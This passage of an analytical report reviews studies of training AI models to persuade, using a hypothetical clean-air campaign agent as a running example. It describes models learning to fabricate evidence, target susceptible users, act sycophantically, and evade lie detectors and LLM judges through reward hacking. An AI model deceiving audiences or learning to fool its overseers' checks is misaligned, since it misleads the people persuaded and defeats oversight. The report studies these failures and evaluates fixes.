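Two results support this explanation. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because a rise that small could hardly have affected persuasion much. The researchers' analysis across all the conditions is more informative. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that making more inaccurate claims increased persuasion.

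Suppose the clean-air group's briefing contains 12 facts, but the agent gets a higher reward for conversations with 25 claims. To reach 25, the agent will have to repeat itself or add claims that aren't in the briefing, which could include the promise to halve asthma admissions. The group would then be spreading a false figure that is no more persuasive than a true one.

An inaccurate claim in these experiments is not quite a fabrication in this report's sense, because the researchers did not limit the models to an approved briefing. The accuracy ratings also depend on GPT-4o. The researchers found a correlation of 0.84 between these ratings and those of two professional fact-checkers, but they checked only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

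### How much of the effect lasted

The researchers recontacted participants from the first study a month later. Some had talked to GPT-4o, and others had read a 200-word message it wrote. The first row of the table comes from the same part of the study as the written message, and the second comes from another set of conversations.

| What participants saw | Effect at once (points) | Effect after a month (points) | Share remaining |
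|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first set | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Conversation, second set | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Written message | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

An effect of more than 3 points after a month is substantial for a single conversation of about nine minutes. But by then, talking to the AI had almost no advantage over reading its message. In the direct comparison, the conversation led by 2.94 points at first, and this lead shrank by 2.84 points over the month. The estimates are imprecise, so some advantage may have remained. Still, a vendor who uses immediate results to sell a text agent is citing the conversation's advantage when it was largest.

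### Why quantity helps: AI against human experts

If the number of claims matters so much, AI has an obvious advantage over people because it can write several paragraphs in a second. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much this speed matters. They used commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without training them to persuade, and told them to use information to make their case. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

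In the three experiments on political opinions, the AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points. Randomly chosen members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after helping to choose the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research.

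To try to close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They also limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed its replies to match their speed. The table compares each condition with the unrestricted AI in the same study, so the gap for the debaters differs slightly from the one implied by the averages above.

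| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The limits had cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People who talked to the limited AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by almost 12 points on each scale. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

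However, the number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching reportedly added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and did no better. The quality of the debaters' claims, or something else about how people argue, must have compensated for the smaller number.

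Hackenburg and colleagues also found little sign that people could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants feeling they had learned something. A reward based on people's reactions would therefore not favour accurate claims. Complaints would be an unreliable check, as refunds were for the pre-ticked boxes.

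The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group that had discussed something unrelated, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

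The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, which is correct for the averages. But this ratio is very uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is much more certain, give or take about 3.4 pence. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar way, typing to strangers, and participants were giving away money they had only just received.

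For the donation experiment, the researchers instead told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Their own earlier work had found that conversations dense with information, which do best at changing opinions, do less well at getting people to take political action. For the clean-air group, this means an agent trained to raise support in a chat might not be the best one for getting people to attend a council consultation.

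Most of these effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

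### Sales, votes and engagement with a simulated audience

Conversations with tens of thousands of real people cost a lot of money, so many developers would be tempted to use a simulated audience, in which language models play the people the system is trying to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this way. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, the researchers trained a model on 1,024 source texts and tested it on another 1,024.

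The model wrote two messages from each source text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people, each with their own short biography. Each simulated person compared the two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose a message. El and Zou used these results in two ways.

- **Rejection fine-tuning** keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to write more like the winner.
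- **Text feedback** does the same but also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages. The idea is that a comment can tell the model which part of a pitch worked, whereas a vote applies to the whole pitch.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text it is meant to learn. For text feedback, the loss for one pair of messages is

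−log p(winning message) − λ × the sum over the audience of log p(thoughts).

El and Zou set λ to 1. Setting it to 0 turns the formula into rejection fine-tuning. Neither version includes a term for accuracy, although the models were instructed to stay truthful and keep to the source.

The trained models then competed for votes against their untrained versions, where a 50% share was a tie. In social media, Qwen won 57.5% of the votes after text feedback. In elections, Llama won 54.9% after text feedback, and in sales it won 56.3% after rejection fine-tuning. Qwen barely improved in sales, winning 50.1% after rejection fine-tuning and 50.5% after text feedback.

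El and Zou used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that labels text, to check messages for several faults. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB).

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
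| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. More than 95% of the posts still passed the disinformation check. The 57.1% increase in Qwen's misrepresentation of products is a rise from about 9 pitches to about 15.

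So few messages were flagged that chance could explain some of the increases. If the messages are treated as independent, Qwen's increase in social media disinformation after text feedback is about four times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for it. None of the other increases for text feedback reaches twice its standard error. They are more convincing together than separately, because nine of the ten faults in that comparison (five for each model) became more common. El and Zou got similar results for most faults when they described the simulated people by demographic traits such as age and income instead of biographies.

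Some of the headline comparisons combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama after text feedback. It also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in election disinformation and populist rhetoric. The social media figures, however, all describe Qwen after text feedback.

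The faults also differ in seriousness. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80, while the article reported at least 78. Both are fabrications, but neither would matter to most readers as much as the clean-air agent's false promise about asthma. In the populist example, the model accused "the radical progressive left" of an assault on the constitution. A fact-checker may find nothing to correct in that phrase, but a candidate might not want it in a campaign.

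### What simulated voters can show

The simulated people in these experiments saw the two competing messages but not the product description, biography or article behind them, so they couldn't tell when a detail was invented. A pitch that mentioned silicone just looked more specific. This design can show that competition for votes is enough to teach a model to make some false claims, even when its instructions say to be truthful. But because the simulated people couldn't penalise fabrication, it can't show how often the same training would produce false claims with an audience that could check.

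El and Zou acknowledge that real people might penalise fabrications because they have other sources of information. In real conversations, however, participants seemed largely unable to detect inaccurate claims. But those participants were judging a single conversation, while residents of a town have months to discuss the claims with their neighbours, read the local paper and hear from opponents of the restriction. The group might persuade residents in every chat with an invented asthma figure and still lose its reputation when they learn that the figure is false.

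Another limitation is that GPT-4o-mini played every member of the audience. Giving it 20 biographies produces more varied answers, but not necessarily 20 independent judgements, so Qwen and Llama may have partly learned what GPT-4o-mini tends to favour. El and Zou cite some evidence that supports simulation, including a study in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results. But the extremal form of Goodhart's law applies here too, because it is easier to predict how people react to ordinary messages than to judge messages that a model has learned to write for the simulation.

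The clean-air group could sensibly use simulated residents to look for faults. If an agent starts inventing deadlines after a day of practice with them, the group has found a fault without misleading any real people. The group should not use simulated residents to estimate how many supporters the agent will win.

### Rewarding users' approval

Developers of ordinary chatbots can often use a much cheaper reward, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give to answers. In a 2024 paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users. The settings included therapy-style conversations, help with bookings and questions about politics. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. In one conversation, a chatbot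 advised a fictional recovering addict called Pedro to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through his week.

When the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and target them, while behaving properly with the rest. This would barely show in average figures. If the clean-air group's agent has 350 conversations, 2% is seven residents, and someone who reads 50 of the conversations at random has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the seven.

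Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptible users into the simulation, so their results don't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour. But they show that a model can find a small group like this without anyone pointing it out.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

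OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May 2025. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is the company's own diagnosis, and it does not show how much the ratings contributed, because several changes were made at once.

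OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured almost the same thing as the reward. A model that has learned to please users will do well on a test of whether they are pleased. The clean-air group keeps its second measure out of the agent's training for the same reason.

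ChatGPT was not trained to win people over to a cause, but a campaign agent rewarded for friendly conversations could also become sycophantic and tend to confirm what people already think. It might tell the owner of an old van that his vehicle will probably be exempt, and his support score would rise until he received his first penalty notice.

### Whether persuasion can improve without a loss of accuracy

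The faults depended on what the audience rewarded. When the reward was a change in opinion, models made more claims and a larger share of them were inaccurate. Simulated customers and voters favoured invented details and attacks on opponents, while simulated users who rewarded harmful advice got more of it. We can't yet rank these rewards by danger, because the researchers applied very different amounts of optimisation pressure. Picking the best of 12 drafts doesn't change the persuading model, whereas reinforcement learning updates it repeatedly.

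The pattern has exceptions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when models of different sizes received the same ordinary chat training. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with 1.83 points more persuasion. This gain did not come from optimising for persuasion, though, and among the commercial models, whose training differed, larger models were not always more accurate. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, a smaller model released more than two years earlier.

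The most direct example is the third study, which added the reward model to commercial models. Persuasion rose by 0.80 points with no detectable loss of accuracy, but because the gain was small, any loss was likely to be small too. Among the Llama models, the share of accurate claims fell by about 1 point for each point of persuasion gained. At that rate, the commercial models would have lost about 0.8 points, which is within the study's margin of error (a loss of up to 1.08 points). The result is compatible with either no loss or the same trade-off as in the Llama models.

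Combining the two training methods might make a model both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations made the Llama models' claims 4.89 points more accurate, while choosing replies with the reward model made them 2.22 points less accurate. If these effects add up, a model using both methods would be about 2.7 points more accurate than the original and about 2.6 points more persuasive. The researchers found no sign that the methods interfered with each other's effect on persuasion, but whether their effects on accuracy add up needs a direct test. Imitation may have helped because many of the example conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the smaller Llama. If so, copying a weaker or less careful model would not have the same benefit.

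In El and Zou's experiments, Llama won more social media contests after training, while its rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The fall is about twice its standard error, so it may be partly luck. The share of Llama's posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 0.98% to 1.37%, a difference that could easily be chance. An owner who checked only for false claims would have approved this model without knowing how often it encouraged unsafe behaviour.

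## Why the reward favours bad tactics, and which fixes hold

The simulated customers and voters in El and Zou's experiments couldn't tell when a message contained an invented detail, and the only safeguard was an instruction to be truthful. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave their models a fixed list of evidence, so that anyone with the list could identify an invented claim. They also compared several ways of preventing such claims and measured how much each one reduced persuasiveness.

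### A prosecutor, a juror and a list of evidence

The cases come from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of them and kept 100 for testing. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of evidence. Another plays a juror and sees a case summary and the prosecutor's arguments, but not the list. The prosecutor argues for conviction in three rounds. After each round, the juror explains its view and reports its belief, a probability from 0 to 1 that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn one starts at 0.1 and is told to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence.

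The prosecutors were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the juror was a larger one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same case and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. The reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score.

Here μ₀ is the juror's starting belief and μ₃ is its belief after the third round. The format score only encourages the model to lay out its answer properly. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but nothing in the formula depends on whether the arguments are true. Other current work uses rewards of this kind. For example, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a Qwen3-4B persuader with a reward that draws on the listener's beliefs.

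### What 100 steps of training did

Training raised the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The juror started with a belief in guilt of 0.1, so the trained models left it about 96% sure of guilt on average, across cases with both strong and weak evidence.

An LLM judge checked the arguments for 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Four of these distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises and rumours. The researchers call the other seven coercive, a looser use of the word than this report's. The most prominent of the seven is "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to believe. One example is announcing that the evidence puts the probability of guilt above 90%, which many people would tolerate from a real prosecutor.

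Fabrications, which are harder to excuse, rose from about 1 per game to more than 6 against the stubborn juror, and the number of different bad tactics per game rose by more than 25%. After training against the neutral juror, the agent made at least one false claim in 73% of games, compared with nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror. An agent trained this way in the clean-air group's town might make up the most claims when talking to sceptics.

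In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45, explaining that there was no eyewitness testimony or confession. This showed the trained 4B model which evidence was missing, and it then presented a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list of evidence, and surveillance video did not exist at the time of the trial, which took place no later than 1913. In a forgery case, the 8B model invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a sworn confession, and numbered them as if they were real items.

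Wei and colleagues then gave the models two tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to adopt habits that raise energy levels. Neither task was part of the courtroom training, yet both models made substantially more false claims after it, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. The house task gives stronger evidence that the effect spread beyond the courtroom because it had 211 versions, while the nutrition task had 28, all drawn from the same five facts.

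### Which tactics moved the juror

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to see which tactics the reward favoured. Because some instructions produce better arguments than others and some defendants face stronger evidence, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each instruction and each defendant before calculating how strongly each tactic correlated with the juror's final belief.

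The tactics most strongly associated with a high belief in guilt included misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information, but also acceptable ones such as logical argument and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point). The reward is therefore the same for a sound inference and a forged confession if they move the juror equally far. Weak evidence limits how far honest argument can move a juror, but a model can always invent stronger evidence. This would explain why models fabricated more with the stubborn juror.

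These are correlations, and the same Qwen3.5 model produced both the belief reports and the tactic labels, so part of the association could come from that model's biases. But training also increased these three tactics the most, which makes the explanation more credible.

Training can only strengthen a tactic that the model already uses now and then. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this with maths problems and LLM judges that sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone bracket, as a correct answer. They multiplied how often the untrained model produced each kind of nonsense by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. In the courtroom, both factors were probably high for false claims, because the models already made about one per game before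 training and the juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true.

### Lying, or failing to recognise a falsehood

Wei and colleagues classify a fabrication as deception if the model recognises that the claim is unsupported but presents it anyway, and as hallucination if the model fails to recognise this. The difference matters to developers because changing the reward might stop deception, while reducing hallucination might require making the model better at checking facts.

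The researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at three stages: before training, after 50 steps and after 100 steps. They then asked the model from each stage whether each claim was true. One version of the test gave the model only the case, the evidence and the claim. The other gave it the conversation up to the point where the claim had appeared, then had the court interrupt with a question the model had to answer truthfully.

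The models accepted some fabrications as true in both versions, so deliberate lying probably can't explain all of them. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, perhaps because they were bolder. A surveillance video in a trial before 1914 is more obviously false than a wrong date. Yet models from late in training were worse than earlier models at recognising the same fabrications. They also made more mistakes in the middle of a conversation than when asked separately.

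Wei and colleagues suggest that playing a prosecutor puts the model under pressure and makes it hallucinate more. Alternatively, a model playing a prosecutor may keep lying when the court questions it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and a model that rejects a claim when asked about it later may not have recognised that it was false while writing it. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, the paper illustrates the test with the claim that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of a killing. This is a statement about missing evidence, which the LLM judge's instructions exclude from fabrications.

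For the clean-air group, asking the agent whether its asthma figure is true would be a poor check, especially after this kind of training.

### Instructions, demonstrations and practice at spotting fabrications

The researchers first added definitions of all 42 tactics to the prosecutor's instructions and forbade the 11 bad ones. They also tried training the model on clean demonstrations, which are example conversations for it to imitate. To produce these, either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, argued 200 of the training cases, and the researchers kept 614 conversations in which the LLM judge found no bad tactic.

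The table shows how these measures, and a penalty on bad tactics, changed the number of different bad tactics per game.

| Fix | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | Before RL | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean demonstrations | Before RL | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean demonstrations | Before RL | −45.1% | −16.4% |
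| Instructions and a penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and a penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The improvements in the first three rows largely wore off once the researchers trained the models on belief shift alone. After 100 steps, models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer bad tactics than the others, but their use of those tactics was rising again too. In one example, a model with the detailed instructions wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims. Its argument then gave a date for a letter and said someone had checked the letter against estate records, but the evidence contained neither detail.

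Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabrications while they learned to persuade. The examples included real evidence, fabricated claims, paraphrased evidence and evidence with one detail changed. Fabricated claims averaged about 10 words and real evidence about 33, so the last two kinds were added to prevent models from scoring well by judging length. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but used about as many bad tactics as models without this training. The penalty reduced bad tactics but didn't make the models much better at spotting fabrications.

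A vendor might therefore truthfully show that its text agent can identify false claims about the vehicle restriction, yet the agent might still make them. The researchers ran their detection training with the original reward, which still favoured false claims, so we don't know whether the training would help if combined with a penalty.

### What a penalty of 0.3 deters

For the penalty, the LLM judge checked each game for the 11 bad tactics, and the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every one it found:

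r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of different bad tactics.

The invented figures below show what this does against a stubborn juror who starts at 0.10. They leave out the format score, which all five arguments could earn equally.

| Argument | Final belief | Different bad tactics | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
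| One minor false claim | 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| An invented confession | 0.85 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Six invented items | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Six invented items, plus telling the juror what to believe | 0.97 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.27 |

A false claim still increases the reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The minor claim adds only 0.20, so the penalty deters it, but the invented confession adds 0.35. Because the penalty counts different tactics and not individual claims, the other five inventions add no further penalty. The model gets the highest reward in the table by inventing freely and no longer pressuring the juror.

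The incentive to lie also depends on the strength of the honest case. If honest argument alone can bring the juror to 0.70, a false claim can add at most 0.30, so lying never increases the prosecutor's expected reward. The remaining incentive is mainly in weak cases, where honest argument helps the prosecutor least. Mistakes by the LLM judge reduce the expected penalty further. If the judge misses one false claim in five, the expected penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and a false claim that adds 0.25 then increases the expected reward.

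A developer could penalise each false claim separately, or raise the penalty's weight. At a weight of 0.9, a bad tactic could increase the reward against the stubborn juror only if the judge missed it. But a higher weight also increases the penalty when the judge raises a false alarm, and the model might respond by avoiding specific facts. Wei and colleagues give results for a weight of 0.3, so their experiments don't show which weight best balances these effects.

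One paper defines aligned persuasion as persuading as well as possible while staying above a minimum standard of conduct, but it trains models with a penalty for falling below that standard. A model that persuades well enough can take the penalty and still earn a higher reward. A developer could enforce the standard by giving every conversation with a false claim a lower reward than any honest one.

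Such a rule would need to start early, because GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same case. If every attempt contains a false claim and gets the same minimum reward, the model has nothing to learn from. After 100 steps against the stubborn juror, nearly every game contained a false claim, so the rule would have come too late. Clean demonstrations at the start would help by ensuring that some attempts are honest.

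### The cost in persuasion, and why false claims outlast pressure

With the detailed instructions and the penalty, 200 steps of training increased belief shift by 27.3% for the 4B model and 26.0% for the 8B model. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised these gains to 31.0% and 48.5%. Without a penalty, 100 steps increased belief shift by about 76% and 132%. The starting points differed, so the comparison is rough, but the penalty clearly removed a large part of the gain.

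The system's owner should not count all of this as a loss, because some of the extra belief came from confessions that didn't exist.

Wei and colleagues also show how a 4B model with GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and the penalty argued the theft case. The model invented no confession or video, and the juror's belief still reached 0.82 after two rounds. It did stretch the evidence, for instance by calling an ordinary back room "the hidden room". The researchers chose this single example, but it shows that a model can persuade the stubborn juror without inventing documents.

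Most of the reduction in bad tactics came from coercive tactics, and distortive ones were harder to remove. Three differences probably contribute. A model can drop a phrase such as "the probability of guilt is now 98%" without weakening its case, but if it drops an invented confession, it loses its strongest evidence. The penalty for false information is also the same however many false claims the model makes. Finally, most coercion is recognisable from its wording alone, while recognising a false claim requires comparing it with the evidence, which the models often got wrong.

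The LLM judge could also miss vague falsehoods, because it is told to count a claim as false information only if it includes an invented detail, such as a person, document, date or number. When in doubt, it must not count the claim. These rules avoid false alarms, but "this will halve asthma admissions" would count and "this will transform children's health" probably wouldn't. Penalising only the claims that count could therefore teach an agent to be vague instead of accurate.

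### Penalising false beliefs instead of false claims

Abdulhai and colleagues tried a penalty that doesn't depend on a list of tactics. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares what the listener believes with the truth:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) ÷ number of the speaker's messages.

Suppose a van owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the restriction will cost him money, and in fact it will. He asks the clean-air agent about costs, it replies with a true remark about children's lungs, and his estimate falls to 30%. His distance from the truth has grown from 0.4 to 0.7. A fact-checker would pass the reply, but this measure would penalise it. In a test with 60 conversations, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception. Four alternatives, which counted or rated deceptive statements or tracked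 changes in belief, had correlations of 0.58 to 0.74.

The researchers used the house-viewing task to find out whether training could reduce it.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered demonstrations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against false beliefs | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 77.6%, but success at the task also fell by about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in performance, yet with some 2,400 test conversations, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. The filtered demonstrations look like the better choice for many owners, since they halved misalignment with almost no loss of performance.

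This seems to conflict with the courtroom result, where the benefit of clean demonstrations wore off. The results probably differ because Wei and colleagues, unlike Abdulhai and colleagues, went on to train their models for persuasion. A group that is satisfied with a model trained on good examples can skip that further training. In both studies, instructions alone were unreliable. When Abdulhai and colleagues told models to be truthful, belief misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for a Gemma model but rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for the 70B Llama model.

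The belief measure requires a list of true facts and a reliable estimate of what the listener believes. In these experiments, a language model made that estimate. The 77.6% figure comes from the measure used as the reward, so it may partly reflect the trained model learning to score well on that measure.

### When a model learns to satisfy its judge

A model can avoid any automatic penalty either by stopping the bad behaviour or by behaving badly in ways the judge misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which happens. Their lie detector was a simple program that read a language model's internal activity. In their scheme for labelling training examples, an honest answer scored 1 point, a detected lie scored −1, and an undetected lie scored 2.

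If the detector catches a share q of lies, an average lie earns

2 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 2 − 3q.

With GRPO, models lied in over 85% of answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. By a simple calculation, lying should earn more than the 1 point for honesty only if the detector catches less than one third of lies. The calculation fails because it assumes average lies, while a model that tries many answers can learn which lies get through. One model lied in 93% of its answers with a detector that caught 57% of lies, and in 8% with one that caught 95%.

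Another safeguard was a penalty for moving too far from an honest starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to about 90% undetected lies. With a very weak penalty, the answers were reduced to a template that opened with a caution and an approximate figure. A training method that compares existing answers, without letting the model try new ones, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

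Wei and colleagues used a weak penalty of this kind in their courtroom experiment. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but a stronger penalty would be natural to try, especially after clean demonstrations.

The judge's accuracy matters for LLM judges too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using an LLM judge that awarded points from a checklist. Three stronger models then reviewed the points. With a weak judge, the share of newly won points that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while its reward kept rising.

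A stronger judge couldn't make up for an incomplete checklist. Reviewers who used the checklist preferred the trained model, but those who didn't preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Wei and colleagues' 11 bad tactics are also a checklist. Their 31 acceptable tactics include time pressure, artificial scarcity and priming, which they describe as often working unconsciously. Several of these could be manipulation under this report's definitions, but the penalty wouldn't apply to them.

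LLM judges can also filter out bad examples during training instead of reducing the reward. Williams and colleagues tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Filtering helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

### How far the courtroom results apply

In the courtroom experiment, one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and also acted as the judge, which labelled the tactics and supplied the penalty. Some of the 55–72% fall in bad tactics could therefore reflect prosecutors learning to disguise them. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judge's labels on 30 conversations, including some from models halfway through penalty training. That is fairly reassuring, although the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own. The researchers also found similar trade-offs when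 they replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but this did not test the judge.

The prosecutor models were small by current standards. A 14B model behaved much like the 4B and 8B ones, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the smallest models, but Wei and colleagues did not train a frontier model. Larger models may be better at recognising their own fabrications, but also at finding what a judge misses. By the researchers' measures, their best small models reached about the same balance of persuasion and conduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which the researchers had not trained.

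The simulated juror is a more serious limitation. It was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had little reason to doubt a surveillance video. Residents have no such instructions, though people in the conversation experiments also seemed poor at detecting false claims. Jurors from different model families may also react differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) estimated the persuasive effect of Gemini 3.1 at 0.08 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.49 on Gemma 4-31B.

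*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight language models with people on a Reddit forum where users say which replies changed their minds. The models judged 3,016 pairs of successful and unsuccessful replies, and disagreed with the users 41–46% of the time. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so replacing one simulated juror with another is a limited test of whether a result would hold for people.

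The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise and authoritative sources, and too little to emotional appeals. This may help explain why the prosecutors invented forensic examiners and official records. With real residents, the same reward might strengthen appeals to fear or guilt instead. Wei and colleagues class those appeals as acceptable, so their penalty would not stop an agent from returning to a parent's fears each time she asked about the cost.

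## Measuring what the system did to its audience

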